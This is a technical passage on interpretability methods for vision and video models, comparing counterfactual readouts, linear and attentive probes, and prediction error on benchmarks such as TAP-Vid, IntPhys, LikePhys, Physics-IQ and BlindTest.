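To measure optical flow, Bear and colleagues add a small colored marker to the first frame and find where it reappears in the predicted second frame. Let *x* be the first frame, *z* the visible patches of the second, and Ψ the network. For a point *i* in the first frame:

1. Have the network complete the second frame from the unedited input, which gives Ψ(*x*, *z*).
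2. Add a marker δ at *i* and complete the frame again with the same patches, which gives Ψ(*x* + δᵢ, *z*).
3. Subtract one completion from the other to get the response, |Ψ(*x* + δᵢ, *z*) − Ψ(*x*, *z*)|.
4. Find the point *j* where the response is largest. The flow at *i* is *j* − *i*.

Suppose the marker has a brightness of 100 and is on a ball at (40, 60), measured in pixels from the left and top of the frame. The two completions differ by 90 at (52, 57), by 5 at (80, 20) and by less than 5 everywhere else. The estimated flow is (52 − 40, 57 − 60) = (12, −3), so the ball moves 12 pixels to the right and 3 up.

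The estimate fails if one of the visible patches covers (52, 57), because the network does not predict pixels it is given. The largest difference might then be 3, which is 3% of the marker's brightness. The researcher discards such runs, repeats the procedure with other choices of *z* and averages the rest. If the largest difference is tiny for every choice, the point has probably gone behind something or left the frame, so the procedure also detects occlusion.

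The marker itself can cause errors. A large one may look like nothing in the training videos, and the network may fail to detect a very small one. Bear and colleagues therefore consider the ratio of the response to the marker as the marker shrinks toward zero. This is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input:

J(*i*, *j*) = ∂Ψ(*x*, *z*)ⱼ / ∂*x*ᵢ

J(*i*, *j*) measures how strongly a tiny change at point *i* in the first frame affects point *j* in the prediction. The flow that ends at *j* is then

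flow(*j*) = *j* − argmaxᵢ |J(*i*, *j*)|

where argmax picks the first-frame point with the largest effect. In the example, (52, 57) responds most to (40, 60), which gives (12, −3) again. If a point responds to nothing in the first frame, it has only just come into view. Standard software can compute these derivatives in parallel, which is faster than placing a marker at every point.

### Objects from a moved patch

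To find objects, Bear and colleagues start from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on infants, who at first group visual elements into an object only when the elements move together. They define a "Spelke object" as physical stuff that moves together in everyday interactions. To find one in a still image, they:

1. pick a patch, for example on the side of a cup;
2. make a second frame that is blank except for this patch, copied to a slightly different place;
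3. have the network complete the second frame;
4. compute the optical flow between the original image and the completion;
5. count every pixel that moved as part of the same object.

The derivative form of this procedure measures how much the flow at one point changes when the researcher changes the second frame at another point. Flow is itself a derivative of the network's prediction, so repeatedly differentiating the same trained network gives both flow and segmentation.

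One moved patch is often ambiguous. The network may respond as if the camera had moved, and shift the whole scene, so Bear and colleagues trained a version that also receives data on camera motion, then set that input to zero. An animal's leg may move without its body, so they try many motions and group points that tend to move together. When one object rests on another, moving one may move both, so they add a patch that stays in its original place, which makes the network predict that only one object moves.

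### Does the concept lie in the model or in the readout?

Bear and colleagues conclude that the network has implicitly learned the concept of a Spelke object. A skeptic could reply that the researchers supplied the concept when they decided to treat pixels that move together as one object. To separate what the network learned from what the researchers supplied, suppose a researcher applies the procedure to four imaginary networks, each time moving a patch on the red side of a cup with a white handle.

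| What the network does with the moved patch | "Object" the procedure finds |
|---|---|
| Moves only that patch | The patch |
| Moves all connected pixels of a similar color | The cup without its handle |
| Moves the whole scene | The entire image |
| Moves the cup | The cup |

The procedure finds the outline of the cup only if the network's prediction contains it. So although the researcher decides to call the outline an object, the outline itself comes from the network. This is an advantage over a probe trained on labeled outlines, which could learn what objects look like from the labels.

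A few convincing outlines are weak evidence, as the second row shows. A network that groups pixels by color gives the same result for a plain red ball as one that has learned which things move together. As with the negated questions about capitals, the test needs cases that distinguish these networks, such as objects of several colors and neighboring objects of the same color.

The procedure can also miss a boundary that the network has learned. If a cup stands on a saucer, an accurate network may predict that both move together, and the procedure will count them as one object. Bear and colleagues note that such errors become more common as the network's model of motion improves. A fixed patch on the saucer solves the problem, but a researcher who places it by hand is using their own knowledge of where the cup ends. Bear and colleagues instead choose the moving and fixed patches by how much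 the motions they produce overlap.

Even a perfect outline does not show how the network produces it. The network might have an internal state for each object, or it might compute separately for each pixel whether that pixel moves. This difference does not matter on the ability view of concepts, but on the representation view a researcher would still have to find a candidate state and change it.

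*Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals* (2025) trains a network to generate a marker suited to the appearance of each point. Training uses no flow labels and instead rewards flow estimates that help another network predict the next frame. Learning the marker means the researcher no longer has to choose one arbitrarily, but it also makes the readout more like a flexible probe, because the marker generator could learn some of what the researcher hoped to find in the original network. Hewitt and Liang's comparison with an untrained network would be a useful check here too.

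### Benchmark results from later models

The evidence from 2023 was mostly example pictures, and the real videos Bear and colleagues used for flow had no correct answers to compare with. The same Stanford group has since measured the method's accuracy in *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (Kim, Aw and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a 7-billion-parameter video model that uses the LRAS (local random access sequence modeling) architecture.

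The original network produces a single prediction for each pixel. If a ball might go left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blur of both, and the marker fades into it. LRAS instead assigns a probability to each possible content of a patch. Kim and colleagues' method, KL-tracing, compares these probabilities with and without the marker:

D(*j*) = Σ Pⱼ(*v*) log [Pⱼ(*v*) / P′ⱼ(*v*)]

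The sum runs over all possible contents *v* of patch *j*. P is the distribution without the marker, and P′ is the distribution with it. The patch with the largest D is the marker's estimated destination.

Suppose adding the marker raises the probability that a patch contains a bright dot from 2% to 30%. An image generated from these probabilities will usually show no dot there, but D is 0.98 log(0.98/0.70) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.30), or about 0.28, compared with 0 for a patch that the marker does not affect. Kim and colleagues observed cases in which the marker changed the probabilities but was missing from the generated image. As with the language model that leans toward "is", the video model's probabilities contain information that its final output does not show.

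The test used TAP-Vid, a benchmark for tracking points in video. Its DAVIS set contains real videos with human labels, and its Kubric set contains computer-generated videos. The error is the average distance between the predicted and correct positions. "Close" is the share of predicted points that fall within a set distance of the correct position, averaged over several values of that distance.

| Method | DAVIS error | DAVIS close | Kubric error | Kubric close |
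|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original counterfactual world model | 23.5 | 26.3% | 11.6 | 41.6% |
| RAFT (trained on labeled flow) | 25.3 | 54.4% | 5.6 | 82.2% |
| SEA-RAFT (trained on labeled flow) | 20.2 | 58.7% | 6.5 | 84.6% |
| Doduo (weakly supervised) | 13.4 | 48.5% | 5.3 | 72.2% |
| LRAS with KL-tracing | 11.2 | 65.2% | 5.1 | 81.7% |

The original model placed only about a quarter of the points in real videos close to their correct positions, so the pictures from 2023 made it look more accurate than it was. LRAS, which was trained without flow labels, did better on real videos than systems built for the task. SEA-RAFT still placed more points correctly than LRAS in the computer-generated videos, which resemble the data such systems are trained on.

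In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, two frames of a Newton's cradle both show four balls in the middle, but not the same four. A system that only matches similar-looking regions would pair the wrong balls, whereas LRAS with KL-tracing found the right one. This counts against the idea that the method relies only on such matching, though it is a single example. The benchmark results also suggest that the model's predictions contain detailed information about motion.

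The same procedure worked poorly with two other video models. On a 3% subset of DAVIS, with pixel differences as the readout, the average error was 8.5 for LRAS, at least 35 for NVIDIA's Cosmos and 75 for Stable Video Diffusion. Cosmos generates a frame in a fixed order from the top left. When Kim and colleagues gave it the top tenth of the second frame, which reveals little about motion elsewhere, it mostly repeated the first frame. Stable Video Diffusion encodes the frame as a whole, so a small edit changed unrelated parts of the picture. These results show that the models are hard to test this way, but they don't establish how much information about motion the models have.

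Replacing pixel differences with KL-tracing reduced LRAS's error on the same videos from 8.5 to 5.1, with the network unchanged. A score therefore depends on both the network and the readout. Researchers comparing two networks should use the same readout for both and check that it suits each one.

Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, used LRAS to test whether objects move correctly when a researcher specifies a motion. Copying a patch suggests motion but also changes the area's appearance, so they trained the model further to accept motion directly, as arrows at a few points. On a benchmark for moving and rotating objects in photographs, the model scored 0.797 for putting the object in the right place, compared with 0.722 for the best of three image-editing systems. This is better evidence than a completion that looks good, because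 the benchmark specifies where the object should end up.

To find object outlines, Kotar and colleagues at first measured motion in the completed image with SEA-RAFT, a system trained on labels, though the rest of their method needs none. After the further training, the model could predict the motion itself, and the outlines became cleaner. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) introduced SpelkeNet, which also predicts motion directly. The researchers apply many "virtual pokes" to an image and group the points that are predicted to move together. SpelkeNet outperformed SegmentAnything, a well-known system trained on labeled segments, on a new benchmark called SpelkeBench.

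That comparison partly reflects how the researchers defined an object. According to *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026), SpelkeBench has 500 internet images and 50 from robots. For the internet images, its makers removed annotations of background regions and immovable objects, so that each remaining segment would be something that moves as a unit. SegmentAnything did not learn from this definition. The result is good evidence that SpelkeNet finds movable objects, but not that it has a better concept of an object in general.

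### Models that fill in images well but score lower on probes

Completions and linear probes support different conclusions about masked autoencoders, a type of vision model. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divide an image into 196 patches and hide 75% of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into activations, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from them. The completions are often plausible even when they differ from the original image, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the model has learned many visual concepts.

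They then tested whether the encoder helps with ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 categories. They used a linear probe and fine-tuning, which trains the whole encoder further on the labels. They compared the results with those of MoCo v3, a contrastive model. Contrastive training usually makes activations similar for two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and dissimilar for different images. All the models in the table use the same large network design, ViT-L.

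| Training before the labels | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder: fill in pixels | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| BEiT: fill in codes that stand for patches | 52.1% | 85.2% |
| MoCo v3: match altered versions of an image | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| None | not reported | 82.6% |

MoCo v3 scores highest on the linear probe but falls behind both models that fill in images after fine-tuning. The contrast is greatest for BEiT, which scores more than 25 points below MoCo v3 on the probe but above it after fine-tuning.

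Kaiming He and colleagues describe linear probing and fine-tuning results as "largely uncorrelated" across different versions of the masked autoencoder. Most clearly, increasing the decoder from one block of layers to eight raised probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuning accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a small decoder, the encoder's last layers have to do more of the pixel reconstruction, which makes their activations less suitable for a linear classifier. This affects fine-tuning less because fine-tuning can change those layers.

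"Uncorrelated" is too strong. Across the 19 distinct versions with both scores listed, the correlation is about 0.5, or about 0.35 without one version that hid large blocks of the image and did badly on both measures. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) found nearly identical trends for the two measures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. A probe can therefore be a reasonable guide for comparing similar models but a poor one for comparing models that learned from different tasks.

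### Better completions do not ensure better probe scores

Bisulco and colleagues also found that adding layers to the decoder reduced the error in the filled-in pixels, but that probe accuracy was highest with only two to four decoder layers. After fine-tuning, a model with a single decoder layer reached 95.26% accuracy, within 0.3 percentage points of the best. They conclude that a smaller reconstruction error does not imply higher accuracy in either probing or fine-tuning.

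Some of their other comparisons are less informative. Hiding fewer patches also reduces the error, but it makes the task easier, so a lower error does not mean that the model has learned more. A result from He and colleagues has the same problem. Keeping one patch in every group of four, in a regular grid, gave sharper completions than random masking but lower probe accuracy (66.0% versus 73.5%). The decoder comparison avoids this problem because the task stays the same. The two measures are still partly related, since longer training reduced the error and kept raising probe accuracy.

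### Why the measures differ

Filling in pixels does not require the categories that people use to label photographs. If a dog takes up a fifth of a picture, most of the hidden pixels show grass, sky or furniture, and errors on those pixels count as much in training as errors on the dog. To fill in a missing ear, the network needs the color of the fur and the angle of the head, which do little to distinguish dogs from cats.

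Bisulco and colleagues show mathematically what a simplified masked autoencoder learns. Its encoder *A* and decoder *B* are both linear, *X* contains the training images, and the mask hides each patch with probability *m*. The average error is then

‖*X* − (1 − *m*)*XAB*‖² + *m*(1 − *m*)‖*GAB*‖²

The first term is small when the network reconstructs the images accurately. The matrix *G* reflects correlations between pixels in the same patch. Because the mask hides all the pixels in a patch together, the second term discourages the network from relying on these correlations, and the network has to use information shared between patches instead. On artificial data in which each value resembles its neighbors, the encoder gave the most weight to values at the edges of patches, because these best predict the adjacent patch. Such features help fill in missing patches regardless of what the picture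 shows.

Contrastive training instead teaches a model to match crops of the same photograph. The crops differ in position and detail but often share a main subject, so the model can match them by encoding the subject and ignoring the rest. *Stare at What You See* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compared which parts of an image different models attend to. DINO, which is also trained to match altered versions of an image, concentrated on one prominent object, while the masked autoencoder picked up more texture.

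Xue and colleagues also list probe scores, which vary widely with what a model is trained to predict. With the smaller ViT-B design, the masked autoencoder, which predicts pixels, scored 68.0%, MoCo v3 76.7% and DINO 78.2%. BEiT v2 also fills in hidden patches, but its targets come from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and it scored 80.1%. A model trained to reproduce CLIP's activations without any masking scored 80.3%. Filling in hidden patches therefore does not by itself cause the low scores of pixel-based models. CLIP's activations already separate many categories linearly, and a model trained to reproduce them learns activations that do the same.

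The other part of the explanation is that the masked autoencoder has information about categories in a form that a linear classifier can't fully use. He and colleagues tested this by training only the last layers of the encoder. In a version with shorter training, the linear probe reached 73.5%. Training half of the last block, which amounts to adding a small nonlinear classifier, raised accuracy to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. MoCo v3 did better than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe, but worse whenever they trained one or more blocks. With four blocks trained, it was 2.6 points behind.

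The trainable layers could have learned part of the task from the labels, as Hewitt and Liang's perceptrons did with random tags. But this cannot easily explain the masked autoencoder's lead, because MoCo v3's layers could have done the same and it still scored lower. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the masked autoencoder's activations contain more information that a small nonlinear network can use than MoCo v3's do, but less that a linear classifier can use.

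Full fine-tuning is weaker evidence about what the model learned in pretraining, because it changes every weight. A network with no earlier training reached 82.6% from the labels alone, and the masked autoencoder reached 85.9%, so the advantage from pretraining is 3.3 points. Fine-tuning measures how useful a network is as a starting point. The experiments that freeze most of the encoder come closer to measuring what its activations contain.

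Neither fine-tuning nor a probe shows whether the masked autoencoder's completions depend on categories. Bear and colleagues suggest how a completion could show this. A model that fills in a trunk on an elephant's body but not on a rhino's must distinguish the two animals in some way, although both are large, gray and leathery. A researcher could hide the heads in many such pictures and check whether the model fills in the right head. The visible parts would have to be similar in color and texture, so that the model could not succeed by matching the skin alone.

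## Do video models represent physics that their predictions do not show?

A video model can fill in single frames convincingly and still get events wrong, for example by making an object vanish behind a screen. Researchers judge how well a model represents physics either from its predictions or with a probe trained to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. The two methods have led to different conclusions about the same families of models.

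### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists show infants two scenes that match except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to reappear. In the version for video models, prediction error takes the place of looking time:

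1. Give the model the first frames of a video and have it predict what follows.
2. Measure the distance between the prediction and what actually follows. Researchers call this distance "surprise".
3. Do the same for a matching video in which something impossible happens.
4. Count the pair as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video.

This is a completion test on a minimal pair, and its margin is error(impossible) − error(possible).

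*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to V-JEPA, a Meta model that predicts activations instead of pixels. An encoder network turns the video into activations, and a predictor network uses the activations of the visible parts to predict those of the hidden parts. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder that predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks.

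Untrained networks are a necessary baseline because some benchmarks contain visual cues unrelated to physics. In GRASP's videos about whether an object has support, untrained networks averaged 58.4%, compared with 98.1% for a smaller version of V-JEPA. The smaller version also did significantly better than untrained networks on object permanence in all three benchmarks. But it was not significantly better on solidity, collisions or constant color in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The 98% on IntPhys therefore does not indicate a general grasp of physics. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the scores are biased somewhat upward.

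### Does the error follow the violation?

Something other than the violation may cause a larger error for the impossible video. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this with V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and made two endings for each scene. The table shows the average error across 256 versions of these scenes.

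| Scene | Ball stops at platform height | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, larger error | impossible, smaller error |
| Opening | impossible, larger error | possible, smaller error |

V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the ball stopped in both the opening and platform scenes, so the error depended on the ball's motion. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded instead that the model detects a ball hovering in the air.

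Hristov and colleagues also set a single error threshold above which a clip counts as impossible. This threshold classified 80.7% of the clips with openings correctly but only 27.1% of those with platforms, and it flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. An auditor who used prediction error as an alarm would get false alarms on most ordinary events like these. The experiment used a later model and different scenes, so it does not overturn the original V-JEPA's score of 98% on IntPhys.

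Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether the extra error appears where and when the violation occurs. They marked the patches where the possible and impossible videos differ, starting from the first frame that shows a difference, and compared the error in those patches with the average error over everything the model predicted.

For a small V-JEPA model early in its training on videos from children's head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Only the local measure was correct on 24 of these, and only the global one on 19. This model is a poor test case because it was right on 47% of pairs by the local measure and 44% by the global one, which is no better than guessing. A similar model trained on recordings from three children is more informative. On videos about continuous motion, its accuracy was about 80% by the global measure but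 54% by the local one, so much of its apparent success came from prediction errors elsewhere in the picture. For a larger V-JEPA model, accuracy on the same videos was higher by the local measure, at 73% compared with about 68% by the global one.

The local measure can miss relevant error outside the marked patches. V-JEPA's encoder mixes information between patches, so a violation in one place can change the activations in another.

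### Probes judge VideoMAE differently

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of several video encoders to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and jumped to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably show one. VideoMAEv2's prediction error distinguishes possible from impossible videos on this benchmark only about as well as an untrained network's does, yet a linear probe on its activations can tell them apart.

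The comparison favors the probe, because it is trained on labeled examples of violations and prediction error uses no such labels. The choice of probe also matters. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with attentive probes, small networks that can weigh and combine activations from different places and times. It uses IntPhys2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on the same benchmark, and *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results from prediction error.

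| Measure on IntPhys2 | V-JEPA | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE | VideoMAEv2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, pairs | 53.8% | 57.5% | – | 53.8% | 50% |
| Linear probe, single videos (Hristov and colleagues) | – | 57.9% | – | 49.2% | 50% |
| Linear probe, whole scenes (Punzo and colleagues) | 48.4% | 38.6% | 31.4% | 51.0% | 17% |
| Attentive probe, whole scenes (Punzo and colleagues) | 64.7% | 66.0% | 73.9% | 58.8% | 17% |

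In the last two rows, each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, and the probe must score both possible ones above both impossible ones. Random scores would do this one time in six.

VideoMAE scores lowest of the four models with Punzo and colleagues' linear probe and highest with their attentive probe, while VideoMAEv2 scores highest with the linear probe and lowest with the attentive one. The attentive scores varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for V-JEPA 2. An attentive probe can also learn more of the task from the labels than a linear probe can. These results do not support a ranking of the models, but they show that a pixel predictor's activations can contain information about violations that its prediction error barely reflects.

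### Where the information appears inside the encoders

Joseph and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy peaked in the middle third of V-JEPA 2 and declined toward the output. When they trained a new predictor on each layer of the encoder and repeated the violation-of-expectation test, the middle layers again did best. They suggest that the last layers serve the training task of predicting activations and need not preserve information about particular objects. If so, a model's middle layers may contain information that its predictions do not reflect.

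To find out how this information arises, the researchers blocked part of V-JEPA 2's attention, the operation that brings in information from other patches. They blocked attention to nearby patches or moments only in the layers where the probe's accuracy jumps, then ran probes for three properties.

| What they blocked | Possible or impossible | Direction of motion (R²) | Object category in still images |
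|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% | 0.97 | 33.7% |
| Patches nearby in space | 62.2% | 0.93 | 33.5% |
| Patches nearby in time | 51.9% | 0.83 | 30.3% |
| Both, at shorter distances | 61.7% | 0.14 | 33.1% |

Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced the probe's accuracy on impossible events almost to chance but did little harm to object recognition, so the damage was fairly specific. This identifies a computation that lets a probe detect impossible events, but it does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses the information, because every column reports a probe's score rather than the model's own prediction.

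The information also does not seem to be stored as one reusable physical variable. The activation directions that encode an object's motion overlapped with those that separate possible from impossible events no more than random directions would. Joseph and colleagues could not change the decoded direction of motion by moving activations along a single probe's direction, which left an average error of more than 80 degrees. Moving activations along all the directions they had found reduced the error to less than half a degree. They conclude that these models do not work like a physics engine, which would store motion once and reuse it for every judgment.

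### Running a video generator backward

V-JEPA and VideoMAE learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. Many video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video in many small steps. To probe a diffusion model for physics, a researcher needs its activations for videos known to be possible or impossible, but the model ordinarily processes only noisy versions of the videos it is generating.

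Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, solve this by running the generator backward. The models they study work on a compressed form of the video, which a separate network called an autoencoder produces. Let *Z*ₖ be the compressed video at step *k*, where the first step is pure noise and the last is the finished video. At each step, the generator computes a velocity *v* and moves a short way along it:

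*Z*ₖ₊₁ = *Z*ₖ + Δt · *v*(*Z*ₖ, *t*ₖ)

To go backward from a real video, they subtract instead:

*Z*ₖ = *Z*ₖ₊₁ − Δt · *v*(*Z*ₖ₊₁, *t*ₖ₊₁)

An exact reversal would use the velocity at the earlier point, which is still unknown, so the method uses the velocity at the later one. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller. Suppose *Z* is a single number whose velocity always equals *Z*, and it reaches 1 after one unit of time. The exact starting point is 0.368. Two backward steps give 0.25, 20 steps give 0.358 and 100 steps give 0.366.

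Esmati and colleagues recorded the activations of three video generators (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) on videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, using 100 steps, and trained a linear probe on each block of layers. Halfway between noise and video, the probes on WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27% accuracy, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. All three generators did better on average than two sizes of V-JEPA 2 and two of VideoMAE. Probes on the autoencoder's output, which is the generator's input, scored 50%.

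Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator itself constructs the physical information. Processing cannot add information about the input, so this is right only in the sense that the generator rearranges information already in the compressed video into a form that a linear probe can decode.

The ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 is also hard to interpret because the scores are averages over all layers. A model that scores 50% in the first third of its layers and 85% in the rest would average 73%, though its best layers match those of a model that scores about 85% throughout. V-JEPA 2 roughly follows this low-then-high pattern in Joseph and colleagues' results. On IntPhys2, where all the models scored between about 55% and 68%, the generators did only about as well as the encoders.

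### Physics or irregular motion?

A probe could separate the videos by detecting abrupt changes instead of violations of physical law. Internò and colleagues provide a comparison, using four image encoders that were not trained on video. They ran each frame through an encoder separately and measured how smoothly the activations changed over time, for example how sharply their path turned from one frame to the next. They took the video with the less regular path to be the impossible one.

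This simple rule was right for 59–62% of the pairs in IntPhys2, depending on the encoder, slightly better than judging by V-JEPA 2's prediction error. On another benchmark, LikePhys, it was right for 78–81%. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the image encoders represent physics. Their result implies that a model can succeed on these benchmarks without representing physics, so a probe trained on a video generator may rely on the same irregularities.

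Esmati and colleagues found some evidence of more specific information. A linear regression on the generators' activations for videos of a thrown ball predicted the ball's starting position almost perfectly. It predicted the starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 for WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 for the other two generators. A physical prediction would need both quantities, but both are visible in the video, and a model could encode them without following the law that connects them to the rest of the ball's path.

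### Does the generator use what the probe finds?

Two of Esmati and colleagues' results complicate their subtitle's claim that video diffusion models "know more than they show". For the first, they added random noise to the output of one block at a time while the model generated a video, ran the new video backward, and measured how much the probes' plausibility score fell.

| Generator | Block with the best probe | Blocks where noise did the most harm |
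|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B (30 blocks) | 22 | early, especially 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX-2B (30 blocks) | 21 | the first few |
| LTX-2B (28 blocks) | 17 | early and late |

Corrupting early blocks had the largest effect, but physics was easiest to decode from later blocks. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the model establishes physical structure early and that this structure becomes easy to decode only later. Another explanation is that noise in an early block passes through every later block and damages the whole video. The intervention cannot distinguish between these explanations because it disturbs everything in a block, not just the direction the probe found. The measure of plausibility also comes from the probes. A better test would compare removing the probe's direction with removing random directions, and have people judge the videos.

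The second result is that probe accuracy depends on the number of backward steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN-1.3B's probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the model could still reconstruct the original video with only mild loss of quality. A more accurate method of taking the 20 steps recovered some of the lost accuracy. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to video. Since the model can reconstruct a video from a path on which the probe finds little, reconstruction does not depend on what the probe reads. For an auditor, this means that a probe may fail because of how the researcher obtained the activations.

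Physical plausibility can sometimes be detected in a video model's layers even when the model is not following its exact normal path. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) found in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* that plausible and implausible videos were partly separable in the middle layers of video diffusion models, even at high noise levels. According to Esmati and colleagues, that study simply added noise to the compressed videos, which takes the model off its normal path.

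### Do the same generators get physics wrong?

To show that a model knows more physics than its output reflects, a study needs evidence about that output. Esmati and colleagues probe three video generators but do not measure physical errors in the generators' output. They cite two other studies for the claim that video generators fail at basic mechanics outside their training data.

The closest evidence on the same families of models comes from Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, who tested diffusion models without having them generate anything. They made pairs of simulated videos that look alike except that one breaks a physical law. They added the same random noise ε to both and had the model predict the noise. The error is

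L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²

where *x*ₜ is the noisy video and ε̂ is the model's prediction. A lower error roughly corresponds to a higher probability under the model. The score is the share of pairs in which the possible video does not get the lower error, so 50% is guessing and lower is better.

| Generator | Average of 12 scenarios | Pendulum | Waving cloth | River | Orbiting shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
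| Wan2.1-1.3B | 48.0% | 20.0% | 32.9% | 78.0% | 23.3% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 48.2% | 63.3% | 81.4% | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| LTX | 44.7% | 68.3% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 75.0% |

On average, the three models barely preferred possible videos to impossible ones, although probes on models from these families separated possible from impossible events well in IntPhys and InfLevel. This is the best available evidence of a gap between activations and predictions, but the two kinds of test used different videos, so part of the gap may come from differences between the benchmarks.

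The averages also hide strong preferences. CogVideoX-2B favored the impossible video in about four out of five pairs with waving cloth. As with an AUC far below 0.5, the error distinguishes the videos but ranks them in the wrong order. Some impossible videos may be easier to predict, as the ball falling through the platform was for V-JEPA 2.

Studies of generated video measure what a user would see. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Physics-IQ benchmark, which uses 66 filmed events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A model receives either up to three seconds of video or only the last frame, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match. Motamed and colleagues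 filmed every event twice, and a score of 100 means that the generated videos match the real ones as closely as the two recordings match each other.

The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. A model can therefore make realistic-looking videos without getting the motion right. The scores somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two models, because Sora often cut to another camera angle, which the benchmark penalizes. VideoPoet also had several frames to work from, and with only one frame it scored 20.3.

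Scores have risen since then. Internò and colleagues report 50.0 for MAGI-1, a 24-billion-parameter model that continues a video. They also had it generate 16 continuations of each event. Selecting the one with the smoothest activations raised the score to 64.5, and using the real outcome to select the best one raised it to 72.9. A single video can therefore understate what a generator is able to produce.

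Tang and colleagues used a generator's own activations for this kind of selection. They trained a small network to recognize plausible videos from the activations in the middle layers, then used it to drop weak candidates partway through generation. With CogVideoX-2B, this worked as well as picking the best of four finished videos and took 37% less time. The activations contained information that could improve the output, but using it required an added network.

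Esmati and colleagues probe activations computed from a complete video, in which the ball has already vanished or passed through the wall, whereas a generator continuing a video must predict what happens next. A model could detect violations in complete videos and still be unable to predict the correct outcome, so poor continuations would not mean that it represents the correct outcome but fails to generate it. Testing for that would require probing a generator before the outcome appears, on the same events that it then predicts incorrectly.

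## Why do vision-language models misreport what their own image features contain?

Studies of video generators have mostly tested probes and predictions on different videos. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers can more easily compare a probe's answer with the model's on the same picture. They often find that the probe is right when the model is wrong. They disagree about why, but part of the gap comes from how they train the probes.

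### The parts of a vision-language model

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes an activation for each one. A connector, often a very small network, converts these activations into image tokens, which are vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question's tokens and produces the answer.

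Developers usually train the image encoder and the language model separately and join them later. A probe on the encoder shows what information about the image is available to the rest of the system, but not whether the language model has learned to use it. If they joined a good encoder to an untrained language model, the probe's score would stay the same, but the answers would be nonsense.

A failed probe on the encoder does not prove that the information is missing either. The language model gets all its information about the picture through the encoder, so if the picture enables the model to answer correctly, the encoder's activations must contain the information it needed.

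### Do two circles overlap?

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that people find trivial, such as judging whether two circles overlap and counting how many times two lines cross.

| Model | Two circles | Crossing lines | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 41.6% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.6% | 66.9% | 58.5% |
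| Claude 3 Sonnet | 86.5% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.8% | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 24% |

Most models did better when the shapes were farther apart, so misunderstanding the questions cannot explain all the errors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then trained linear probes on two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. The probes solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy both before and after the connector. The researchers conclude that the language model fails to turn the visual information into the right words. However, they could not probe the four commercial models in the table, so the result may not apply to those models.

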